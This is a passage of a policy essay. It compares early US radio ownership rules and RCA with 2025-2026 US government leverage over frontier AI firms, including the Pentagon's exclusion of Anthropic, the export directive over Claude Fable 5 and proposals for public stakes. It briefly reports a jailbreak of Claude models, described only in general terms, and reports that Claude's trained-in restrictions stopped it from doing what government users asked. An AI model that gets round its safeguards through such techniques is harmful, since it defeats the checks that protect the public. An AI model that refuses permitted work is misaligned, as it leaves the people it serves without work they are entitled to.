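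Two other changes deal with problems that senators and Behn discussed in 1934. Companies must now name the trustees of any trust with a significant stake, which partly meets White's objection that registered owners may hold shares for others. Privately held companies also get a protection that public ones already had. If foreign ownership passes the limit because of changes that a licensee could not control or reasonably foresee, the licensee can apply for approval afterwards without expecting a penalty. This largely removes the risk Behn feared, that a company could lose every licence because strangers bought its shares.

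### Owners tied to foreign adversaries

The percentage limits treat all foreigners alike, but the FCC has recently added rules that depend on the owner's country. In May 2025 it barred laboratories controlled by foreign adversaries, including China, from testing equipment for FCC approval. In August it adopted a presumption that companies tied to an adversary are not qualified to land undersea cables in the United States.

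A broader rule followed in January 2026. The FCC's *Protecting Our Communications Networks by Promoting Transparency Regarding Foreign Adversary Control* (2026) requires many licence holders to state whether they are under "Foreign Adversary Control", a term that includes ownership and legal jurisdiction as well as control. The definition covers companies headquartered or chartered in an adversary country, anyone acting under an adversary's direction, and citizens of an adversary country who are not also American citizens or permanent residents.

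The new rule's percentages are much lower than those in section 310. According to *United States*, a summary by the Chinese state research institute CAICT, a 10 percent stake is presumed to give control, and companies under such control must disclose every holder of 5 percent or more. If a Chinese state company owned 12 percent of a broadcaster's parent and there were no other foreign investors, the parent would be well within section 310's 25 percent limit, but the new rule would require the broadcaster to report the stake as presumed adversary control.

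The rule requires disclosure and does not itself force anyone to sell, but a company that fails to comply can lose its licence. The order was due to take effect on June 9, 2026, but as of April the FCC had not yet set the reporting process or deadlines (Reed 2026, *FCC foreign adversary control order takes effect June 9*).

The FCC had already used other powers against some Chinese companies. In 2021 and 2022 it revoked the telecommunications authorizations of China Telecom's and China Unicom's American subsidiaries and of two smaller companies. It found that the Chinese government could use the companies to monitor, disrupt or misroute American communications, and that no conditions on their operations would remove the danger. It based those decisions on who controlled the companies and what they could do with their networks.

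### Security, competition and retaliation

The security argument is strongest when an owner can direct a network or learn its secrets. A general limit on foreign shareholders is a crude way to prevent this, because a British pension fund's shares count the same as a hostile government's. The adversary rules address the danger more directly, but they depend on companies knowing and reporting who owns them.

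Ownership rules also do not stop threats that don't depend on ownership. In support of its new reporting rule, the FCC cites Chinese state-sponsored hackers who broke into at least eight American communications companies and did not need to own shares to do it. Senator Hamilton Kean of New Jersey told Hooper in 1934 that the real danger came from small secret transmitters, not from the big companies whose stations everyone knew.

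There is some evidence that the limits protected established companies. Section 12 imposed conditions on RCA's rivals that RCA already met, and the 1934 proposal threatened Mackay, one of RCA's main competitors. RCA advertised its charter's 80 percent American rule in a 1934 bulletin, which Hooper read to the Senate Committee on Interstate Commerce. Hooper had tried to preserve a competitor to RCA in 1921, so he was an unlikely defender of the company. He said the Navy had not objected to ITT until competition from RCA pushed ITT into radio.

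But the final Act did little harm to ITT, because the company's foreign shareholding was less than half the new limit. The limits did more to keep out new broadcasters, such as a British company wanting its own American stations. They also make it harder for existing broadcasters to raise money or find buyers, which helps explain why the National Association of Broadcasters supported the 2026 protection for accidental breaches.

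Behn's warning of retaliation abroad was weaker, at least in 1934, because other countries already had similar limits. Hooper told the senators that Britain let foreigners own up to 25 percent of its main communications holding company but no stock in the operating company. He also said that the British board was entirely British, though Behn testified that Guglielmo Marconi, an Italian, sat on it. All the directors of French cable and radio companies were French, and Japan's wireless company had a Japanese board with government representatives.

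Later policy gives more support to the idea that one country's limits affect another's. In 1995 the FCC began to consider whether a foreign telecommunications investor's home country gave American companies comparable opportunities. After a 1997 World Trade Organization agreement opened many telecommunications markets, the FCC replaced this test with a presumption in favour of investors from member countries. The presumption did not cover broadcasting, which the agreement had left out.

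## The US government and frontier AI companies, 2025 to 2026

The limits on foreign ownership of radio licensees do not apply to AI companies, because nobody needs a federal licence to build or sell an AI model. In 2025 and 2026 the US government used other powers over frontier AI companies, including military contracts, procurement law, export controls and informal requests to delay releases. Politicians and at least one company also discussed giving the public a share in the companies.

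### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In the summer of 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited the military from using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans".

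In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on February 26. These dates are from a later court opinion, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). According to press reports, Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private production, but he did not carry out that threat.

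Instead, he used a procurement law. On March 3 he determined that Claude presented "a significant supply chain risk", and on March 6 the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by September 2. Meanwhile, OpenAI signed its own contract to provide AI on classified systems.

The law was the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It lets an agency exclude a supplier and bar contractors from using that supplier's products in their work for the agency. The agency head must first find that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The Act defines a supply chain risk as the risk that someone may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise manipulate" it to spy on, deny or disrupt its use.

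### Two courts, two answers

The department had also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under a separate law, so the company sued in two courts. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

Challenges under the 2018 Act go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. On September 25 that court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Rao joined it and Judge Henderson dissented.

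The majority found a security risk based on both the contract and how Claude works. Anthropic trains restrictions into the model, and these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A dispute had also arisen over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in a military operation already under way overseas. The majority concluded that the department could not be sure Claude would perform as needed.

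The court also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It held that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. The California court had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the government's motive. On due process, the majority found that the department had notified Anthropic promptly and given it a fair chance to respond, although the notice came by email the day after Hegseth's determination. The Act normally requires notice beforehand but allows a delay in urgent national security cases.

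The department's practical worry was reasonable, since a military cannot easily plan around software that might not carry out an order. The Act is harder to apply, because its examples describe sabotage and malicious tampering, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and written them into its contract. The words "otherwise manipulate" may be broad enough to cover such restrictions, but they would then also cover many suppliers that build limits into their products.

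Anthropic made a similar point on October 13, when it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, and that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

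The request was apparently still pending on November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to hear it. The prediction was based on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings favourable to the executive. Three cases are a small sample, but the split between the two courts also makes a rehearing more likely. The exclusion stands in the meantime. Anthropic listed the dispute among the risks to investors when it filed to sell shares to the public in October (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

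### The order on early access

OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to government testing before these disputes. In 2024 they signed agreements with what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later agreed to submit new models too, according to The Decoder.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The White House then drafted an executive order on such models. It withdrew one version after technology executives had already gathered for the signing (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, *New AI Executive Order*, 2026). That version would have given the government 90 days with a model before release, according to Tom's Hardware. President Trump signed a milder version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White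 House, 2026), on June 2.

The order set up the following process:

- Agencies would develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
- Developers could volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
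- The government and the developer would choose together which partners got early access, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public might wait much longer. The order also says that nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models.

### Claude Fable 5

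Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control directive covering Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Claude Mythos 5. It required Anthropic to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and its own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, presumably because it had no quick way to check everyone's nationality. Its other models stayed available.

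The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known use of export controls of this kind. Export controls usually restrict the sale of goods or technology abroad, but they can also restrict access by foreigners inside the country.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get around the model's safeguards. Anthropic described the technique as mainly asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It said this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic also said nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities.

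Reports of the government's side were more alarming. The risk intelligence company RANE (2026) wrote that the directive reportedly came after Amazon told the administration about a jailbreak that gave access to Mythos 5, and that the White House was worried about China. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate. The two accounts also differ on which model had the problem. Without the government's evidence, it is hard to say whether the danger justified withdrawing a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

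Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only under a law with a fair and transparent process. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the company restored access 19 days after the directive, on July 1.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

While Fable 5 was still offline, the government asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, which the company had planned to open to everyone on June 26. OpenAI instead gave access to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called the limited release "bad news" and said the government had requested it. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

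The details come from *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by the Center for American Progress, a think tank that is highly critical of Trump. The centre argues that the June order is voluntary in name only, since OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The order's disclaimer does not disprove this, because it limits only what that section authorises. It did not stop the Commerce Department from using export controls, which rest on other laws.

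"De facto licensing" seems a fair description of what happened to GPT-5.6, but two cases in one month do not show that every new model needs approval. The government did not order OpenAI to delay, so nobody knows what it would have done if the company had refused.

The agencies had 60 days to design the voluntary framework. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies reviewed the framework with officials on August 4, and that the White House had no plans to publish it. Only companies that might take part would know the details, so the public cannot check what tests a model has to pass or whether the government treats competitors alike.

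Several senators wrote to the administration for information. Members of Congress introduced two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, that deal with parts of the problem. The Center for American Progress conceded that the action against Mythos 5 may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review.

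### Intel and US Steel

In 2025 the Trump administration acquired special rights in two large industrial companies. The deals are the closest recent precedents for a public stake in a frontier AI developer, though neither company builds frontier models.

Nippon Steel of Japan bought US Steel in June 2025 for about $14.9 billion. The US government approved the purchase on condition that it receive a golden share, which carries special powers but no claim on profits. US Steel needs the government's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, change its name, transfer production or jobs abroad, or cut promised investments. The terms also restrict plant closures and let the government appoint one independent director. In September 2025 the company dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, reportedly after the Commerce Secretary warned that the government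 would use its veto.

The Intel deal gave the government a large investment but little control. In August 2025 Trump demanded that the chipmaker's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign. About two weeks later Intel agreed to sell the government 433.3 million shares, a 9.9 percent stake, for $8.9 billion, or $20.47 a share. The money came from grants the government had already awarded Intel but not yet paid. The government got no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board, with limited exceptions. It also received a warrant to buy another 5 percent at $20 a share, which it can use only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip manufacturing business.

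### Proposals for a public stake in AI

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, made the most far-reaching proposal. On June 18, 2026, he introduced a bill to impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in their own stock. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the tax would apply to AI companies with annual sales above $200 million. A company with other businesses would have to separate them from its AI business, so that the public would own half of only the AI business.

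The shares would go into a fund that could never sell them. A seven-member commission would manage the fund and vote the shares. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, says the commission would use its votes to block decisions that hurt the public. Sanders has mentioned decisions that would cause widespread job losses.

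Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay out 5 percent a year, or a little over $1,000 for each American. The money would have to come from dividends, because the fund could not sell stock. To pay the fund $350 billion a year, the companies would have to pay about $700 billion in total dividends, because the owners of the other half of the stock would receive the same amount. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies do not make a profit, so payments on this scale are unlikely soon.

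Half the stock would not necessarily bring half the votes either. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single share, held by its seven co-founders through a company, that will carry 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. An independent trust generally elects a majority of the board. If the fund held half of Anthropic's ordinary voting shares and this structure stayed in place, it would have about a quarter of the votes and no say over the directors the trust elects. The law would have to override the company's charter to give the public the veto Sanders wants.

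Trump also spoke in favour of a public stake, but in much vaguer terms. In early June he told reporters that he would soon meet AI companies to discuss one, and described an arrangement in which "the American public essentially becomes a partner". He did not say how large the stake would be, who would vote the shares or whether companies could refuse.

OpenAI had been discussing its own plan with White House officials for over a year. In July the Financial Times reported that the company had talked about giving the government a 5 percent stake, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI reportedly proposes handing US government 5 percent stake* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* gives a range of 1 to 5 percent. OpenAI would donate the shares, at no cost to taxpayers, to a "public wealth fund" that would pass returns on to citizens.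 The company had publicly proposed such a fund earlier in the year. Amodei has instead suggested taxing AI companies or capital gains to support people who lose their jobs.

| | Government's stake | How it gets the stake | Influence over the company | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Steel | One golden share | Condition for approving a foreign purchase | Vetoes and one director | In force since June 2025 |
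| Intel | 9.9% at signing | Converted grants | No board seat; votes with the board on most matters | Agreed in August 2025 |
| Sanders's bill | 50% | Tax payable in stock | Votes cast by a public commission | Introduced in June 2026, not enacted |
| Trump's "partnership" | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | An idea for talks with companies |
| OpenAI's reported offer | 1 to 5% | Donation | Aimed at sharing returns | Reported talks, no announced deal |

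Roll Call described Sanders's bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, he will have to introduce it again. Neither of the other two ideas had led to an announced agreement by early July. Anthropic's October filing describes separate classes of stock for the public, employees, the founders, the trust and business partners, but none for the government.

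### Foreign money in AI companies

Several foreign governments own shares in US frontier AI companies through their investment funds. The largest disclosed foreign holding, however, appears to belong to a private Japanese company, SoftBank. In February 2026 it announced another $30 billion investment in OpenAI, which it expected to raise its stake to about 13 percent.

MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company co-founded by the emirate's state fund Mubadala, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The Qatar Investment Authority has invested in Anthropic and xAI. Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, put $3 billion into xAI shortly before SpaceX absorbed it in early 2026. In 2024, a Mubadala company bought about $500 million of Anthropic shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX, according to court filings.

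The companies have generally announced the size of each funding round but not the stake each fund received. The size of a round still puts an upper limit on the stake any one fund bought in it. In February 2026 Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, so all the investors in that round, including MGX and the Singaporean state fund GIC, together bought about 7.9 percent of the company. These stakes are far smaller than the 38.5 percent that three Gulf funds planned to hold in the merged Paramount.

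Founder control further limits what shareholders can do at Anthropic, and its non-voting stock belongs mainly to strategic business partners. But in a memo to employees that Wired published in July 2025, Amodei warned that the prospect of future investment could give Gulf states "soft power" over Anthropic, though he favoured seeking their money. Anthropic's need for capital has grown since then, and its filing disclosed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*).

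### The rules for foreign investors

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of agencies led by the Treasury, reviews these investments for risks to national security. It can impose conditions, and the president can block a deal or order an investor to sell. There is no general percentage cap like the one for broadcasters.

The committee can review any transaction that gives a foreigner control of an American business. A 2018 law also lets it review smaller investments in companies that work with critical technologies or hold sensitive personal data, if the investor gets a board or observer seat, access to nonpublic technical information, or a part in important decisions about the technology or data. If a Gulf fund bought 3 percent of such a company, the committee generally could not review the deal unless the fund also got one of these rights, such as an observer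 seat.

Most filings are voluntary, but some are compulsory. One rule requires a filing when a foreign investor acquires at least 25 percent of the votes in such a company and a foreign government holds at least 49 percent of the investor. None of the known Gulf stakes in frontier AI companies is close to 25 percent. In May 2025 the Treasury announced plans for a faster process for investors from allied countries.

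Companies face stricter rules for classified work. A company needs a facility clearance before it can hold classified information, and it must disclose any foreigner who owns 5 percent or more of any class of its shares. It must also report foreign directors, debts and income above certain levels. The Defense Department then decides whether the company is under "foreign ownership, control or influence". If it is, the company cannot get a clearance until it has dealt with the problem.

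The remedy depends on how much power the foreign owner has. If the owner cannot appoint a director, a board resolution promising to keep the owner away from classified information may be enough. If the owner has a board seat, the company usually needs a formal security agreement and cleared American directors. If the owner controls the company, it may have to hand its votes to American trustees or proxy holders approved by the government. Stanford Hooper argued in 1934 that the Navy could not share secrets with a company that had even one foreign director. The modern rules allow such a company to do classified work if it can keep the secrets from that director.

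## Would a state-brokered private champion work for frontier AI?

RCA was a private company that the Navy helped create so that Americans would control long-distance radio. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Regulating a New Medium* describes it as a private monopoly with the government's approval, a compromise after the fight over government ownership. "Approval" is a little strong, since Daniels never signed the Navy's contract. Still, a government that wants to keep a technology in national hands can create or favour a privately owned company, without owning the technology. Such a company is a state-brokered private champion.

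The case for doing this in frontier AI rests on six premises:

1. Markets will not protect the national interest in who controls the technology.
2. The government has enough leverage over the companies to bring a champion about.
3. One company can gather everything it needs to lead the field.
4. The government will keep its influence after the founding.
5. If the champion abuses its position, the government can correct the abuse in time.
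6. National ownership serves the public.

The argument was only partly sound for radio. The government has at least as much leverage in AI as the Navy had in radio in 1919. But one company would find it much harder to gather what it needs, and there would be much less time to correct mistakes.

Writers on AI policy usually look to other precedents, such as the Manhattan Project, the CERN physics laboratory and the satellite organisation Intelsat. None seems to have used RCA, so the comparison here relies on the historical record.

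### Markets and the national interest

The history of radio partly supports the claim that markets neglect the national interest. In early 1919 General Electric was negotiating to sell its best transmitter to the Marconi companies because it had no other large customer. Secure American communications mattered to the Navy, but General Electric gained nothing extra from them. The Navy was also partly responsible for America's lack of a strong radio company of its own, because for years it had spread its orders among small suppliers when it could have built one up.

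Satellites are a better example. The market would probably have produced an American satellite system, but not the one the government wanted. In 1960 AT&T told the Federal Communications Commission that it planned a global system. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, explains why the US government objected. AT&T was working on satellites in medium orbits, which move across the sky, so the system would need many of them and expensive ground stations. Most telephone traffic ran between the United States and Europe, which gave AT&T little reason to serve poorer countries. The government wanted to reach those countries before the Soviet Union did, and the military wanted satellites that stayed above one spot and worked with simple, portable ground stations. In 1962 Congress therefore created the Communications Satellite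 Corporation (Comsat), a private company, to build a global system with other countries.

Frontier AI does not have the gap that RCA filled, because the leading companies are already American and the known stakes of foreign governments in them are small. People who want a national effort therefore argue instead that private companies cannot stay ahead on their own.

In Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, Benson Pham, a 2026 political science graduate, applies this argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of intellectual work. Pham writes that new data centres can wait up to seven years for a grid connection, and that the world will need $5.2 trillion worth of AI data centres by 2030. Transmission lines and nuclear licences require public authority that no company has. China's best models, once years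 behind American ones, are now months behind.

These are good reasons for the government to speed up permits and grid connections, but not to favour one company. Pham instead proposes a federally chartered consortium in which companies match the government's money and hold a majority on the board. It would coordinate energy and shared computing power, and pay for research that no single firm has enough reason to fund, such as ways of testing whether models do what people intend. It could not develop its own AGI products.

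The model is SEMATECH, a group of fourteen American chipmakers that shared research costs with the Pentagon from the late 1980s. The members set the research agenda, and the consortium could not sell semiconductors. RCA, by contrast, was the sales agent for its owners' equipment, so it had a reason to withhold tubes from its competitors.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has gone further than Pham. Futurism quotes him as saying that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he thought this unlikely on the current path.

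*The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, from the free-market think tank R Street, opposes all of this. It argues that people find out which ideas work through competition, and that officials with a stake in AI would have to guess. Some of today's leading AI firms were unknown to the public a few years ago. RCA's history supports this point. In 1919 the Navy's radio experts backed the company with the best long-wave alternator, and within a few years vacuum tubes and short waves had made the machine obsolete. A government that chose an AI champion in 2026 would also be betting on that company's methods.

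R Street is less convincing when it credits private enterprise with the internet, which Pham attributes to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Both are partly right, because the government paid for much of the early research and private companies built most of the industry. That history supports public funding of research, but it gives no reason for the government to pick a commercial winner.

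### The government's leverage

In 1919 the government could hurt or help a radio company in many ways besides holding its stations. Around the start of the war, Edward Nally of American Marconi asked Stanford Hooper why other companies got government orders and his did not. "Because there are a lot of things about your company we do not like," Hooper answered, by his own account in Howeth. American Marconi then changed how it sold to the Navy. Because of the company's foreign ties, the State Department twice refused in 1915 to help it win concessions in South America. In 1919, when Daniels put off a decision on General Electric's contract, he promised that Federal Telegraph could not build arc transmitters for commercial customers in the meantime.

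The threat of government ownership was useful too. Aitken reports that in August 1919 Owen Young warned his negotiator in London that sending alternators abroad at the expense of the new American company would anger the public and encourage a government takeover. Congress had already rejected Daniels's bill, but General Electric still took the possibility into account.

The US government has equally varied powers over AI companies. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* points out that the companies need government support for chips, power, building permits, contracts and access to foreign markets. The government can also grant or withhold security clearances. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers of powerful models share safety test results and report large computing clusters. In 2026 the Commerce Department took Anthropic's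 two best models offline for 19 days.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares AI companies with arms manufacturers in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). He notes that the government rarely owns shares in firms like Lockheed Martin but controls them more tightly than almost any other business. It decides what they can tell foreigners, stations its own employees in their plants and can put its orders ahead of other customers'. It is also their main buyer, which it is not for AI companies. The Pentagon's contracts of up to $200 million each are tiny beside the $417 billion in future leases that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. Losing a military contract would hurt a frontier company much less than losing chips, electricity or permission to sell abroad.

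So the government probably could push companies into a merger or a special partnership, but it is less clear why it would need to. *Soft Nationalization* predicts that the government will gradually tighten its control over AI companies by combining many separate powers, and that this will satisfy its security concerns in nearly every scenario. It predicts a complete takeover of a company only as a last resort.

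The Cairo Review forecasts something similar. The government would first require reports and tests. Later it would gain a say over who can use the most dangerous models, and eventually it would have companies develop models in secure facilities in return for priority access to chips and power. The companies would stay private but operate "like regulated strategic infrastructure". This seems the most likely of the futures discussed, because much of it has already begun. But most of the steps taken in 2026 were improvised or voluntary, and a later administration could reverse them.

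Using this leverage also has a drawback that the Navy did not face. In 1920, a country that distrusted RCA had few other ways to reach the United States by radio, but a company that now fears losing access to an American AI model can download a Chinese one and run it on its own computers. The Cairo Review argues that each sudden American restriction makes Chinese models more attractive abroad.

Officials can also have plenty of leverage but no clear authority. The naval officers who stopped the alternator sale promised to help General Electric get a monopoly, but only Congress could grant one. After the 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5, the Cairo Review found no clear answer to who had the authority to decide whether a model should be released. A champion founded on promises from officials who lack clear authority could end up, like RCA, without a charter or public duties.

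### Gathering what a champion needs

RCA could dominate long-distance radio because patents let their owners exclude everyone else, including people who had made the same invention independently. Young told a Senate committee in 1929 that before the companies combined, "nobody had patents enough to make a system".

General Electric had more than patents to offer. In August 1919 Ernst Alexanderson wrote a memorandum, which Aitken summarises, on what the company could bring to British Marconi. He admitted that substitutes existed for every part of his transmitting system. He argued that its strength was that one company controlled the complete system and had an engineering and manufacturing organisation that could keep improving it.

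A frontier AI company is in much the same position. Its main assets are its models, staff and computing power, and it cannot legally stop a competitor from training a similar model. Its employees can also leave and start another company, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. Merging two AI companies would combine their researchers and chips, but it would not end a deadlock like the one over the vacuum tube, because each company can already build a complete product alone.

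The government would therefore have to hold the competitors back. Bostrom writes that it could deny them advanced chips, let the chosen company buy them up without antitrust action, or make frontier development illegal without a licence and issue only one. He takes no position on whether one company would be better than several. These measures would be far more coercive than anything the Navy did for RCA, because RCA could exclude competitors mainly through patents.

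One serious argument for a single company has no parallel in radio. A developer whose models are becoming dangerous may want to pause for a few months to test its safeguards. If competitors are close behind, it could lose the lead to a less careful one. A company with no competitors could pause without that risk.

But the length of a safe pause depends on the nearest rival anywhere in the world. If Chinese companies were six months behind, a single American company could pause for about six months before they caught up, and merging the American firms would not change that unless it also lengthened the lead. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a way to lengthen it. Several democratic countries would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, and would ban frontier training outside the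 project. The project would hire one or more existing companies to do the work. This might well allow a longer pause, but it would first speed up the technology it is meant to slow down. Forethought accepts that acceleration in return for more control later.

Forethought's 2024 research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* is more doubtful about putting all Western development into one project. China might respond by merging its own efforts and trying harder to steal American models. One project would have fewer systems to defend and more money for security, but it would be a more tempting target. Its customers would lose the lower prices and better access that competition brings. Fewer outside experts would understand the technology well enough to notice wrongdoing. The note concludes, with little confidence, that centralising is "probably net bad", mainly because it would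 concentrate so much power. The 2026 proposal only partly reverses this view, since it relies on several governments to keep each other in check.

The 2024 note also suggests limiting the damage by having the single project train the models while many private companies adapt them and compete to sell access. The equivalent in radio would have been to require RCA to sell tubes at a fair price to anyone, including its rivals. The Navy never asked for such a guarantee. Even a written requirement would need someone to enforce it, which is harder once there is no other supplier.

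### Influence after the founding

Franklin Roosevelt, who had been ready to sign the Navy's contract with General Electric, doubted this premise from the start. On August 14, 1919, while General Electric was negotiating in London, he told a closed session of a Senate subcommittee that he still preferred government ownership. According to Aitken, he called a state-backed private monopoly the second-best choice and predicted that British Marconi would soon control it. British Marconi did not take control, but Roosevelt was right to doubt that the government would stay in charge.

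The rules on who could own and run RCA lasted, and Congress later wrote similar ones into law, but the Navy lost most of its influence over what RCA did within two years. Howeth writes that naval officers had expected the company to license its patents freely to reputable manufacturers, but it had signed nothing that obliged it to. In December 1921 Navy Secretary Edwin Denby, who had few ways to penalize RCA, told Young that if the company went elsewhere for advice and acted against the opinions of naval officers, it would have to take the consequences.

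The government had also come to need RCA. In October 1921, while Hooper was in France to inspect a radio station, the State Department had him help RCA persuade the French authorities to deal with it. By November he was writing that nobody should rely on Young's word. Once a country has only one company in a field, its officials have to support that company abroad even while they complain about it. R Street quotes the economist Alfred Kahn on a similar tendency among regulators, who come to identify the public interest with that of the existing companies they depend on.

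Comsat gave the government firmer rights. Telecommunications carriers and the general public each got half of its shares, and the President appointed three of its fifteen directors. It also managed Intelsat, the international organisation that owned the satellites. The United States began in 1964 with 60.1 percent of Intelsat's votes and could not fall below 50.5 percent, so nothing could pass without it. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 percent, which meant winning over some Europeans. In return for this early control, the United States promised to renegotiate. Under the permanent agreement of 1973, the American vote could not exceed 40 percent, and Comsat had to give up management of the system by 1979. Forethought thinks the trade was worthwhile because the most important technical choices came early.

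Forethought's 2026 proposal, "Intelsat for AGI", follows this design. Votes would depend on equity, and the United States would hold 52 percent. Companies could buy shares but could not vote. Read literally, these rules could give the United States more power than the proposal intends. If companies bought all of the 23 percent reserved for later investors, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or about 68 percent, just over the two thirds required for a major decision. The better safeguard is that two thirds of the founding countries must also agree. With the nine founders the proposal suggests, the United States would need the support of five others.

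| | Who owns it | US government's say | Foreign participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCA, 1919 | Private shareholders | An observer without a vote | Up to 20% of the votes in total |
| Comsat, 1962 | Carriers and the general public, half each | Three of fifteen directors | Through Intelsat |
| Intelsat, 1964 | Member countries | 60.1% of the votes at first | Some allied votes needed for important decisions |
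| Hamiltonian Journal's consortium | Companies and government share the funding | A minority on the board, audits, and renewal by Congress every five years | Not specified |
| Bostrom's model | Private and public investors worldwide | Regulation, with a promise not to nationalise | Perhaps up to 20% for each country |
| Forethought's Intelsat for AGI | Countries and companies | 52% of the equity | Two thirds of the founders must agree to major decisions |

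R Street worries about the opposite problem, that a government with shares in a company will interfere too much. A second R Street article, written after OpenAI's reported offer of a 5 percent stake, relies mainly on three European cases. In 2015 France spent about $1.3 billion to temporarily raise its stake in the carmaker Renault from 15 to almost 20 percent, which was enough to defeat a resolution that would have kept the state from getting double votes for its shares. After the Airbus A380 fell two years behind schedule, the French president and the German chancellor bargained over which country's factories would lose jobs. Deutsche Telekom, in which the German government kept a large stake, lobbied to protect its old copper network while other European countries moved ahead in broadband.

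The Renault case is the strongest because it shows a minority owner overruling a company's board on a question of control. The others are weaker evidence. R Street concedes that Airbus became a real competitor to Boeing, which private firms in Europe had not managed. Telephone companies without state shareholders have also defended old networks, so Deutsche Telekom's behaviour may have had more to do with its market position than with its owner. RCA also used its control of tubes to shut out competitors, though the government owned none of it. A champion's protected position seems a bigger danger than a small public shareholding.

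R Street's argument about speech is stronger. People use text written by AI models to form their opinions, so a government that can pressure a model's maker may influence what those people read. R Street compares this with broadcasting, and accuses Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, of threatening broadcasters' licences because of their coverage of the Iran war. But Carr's power came from licensing, and a government could put the same pressure on an AI company without owning shares in it if the company needed the government's permission to release models.

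### Time to correct mistakes

The Federal Trade Commission reported on RCA in 1923, and the decree that separated RCA from General Electric and Westinghouse came nine years later. The current AI boom, counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, has lasted less than half that long.

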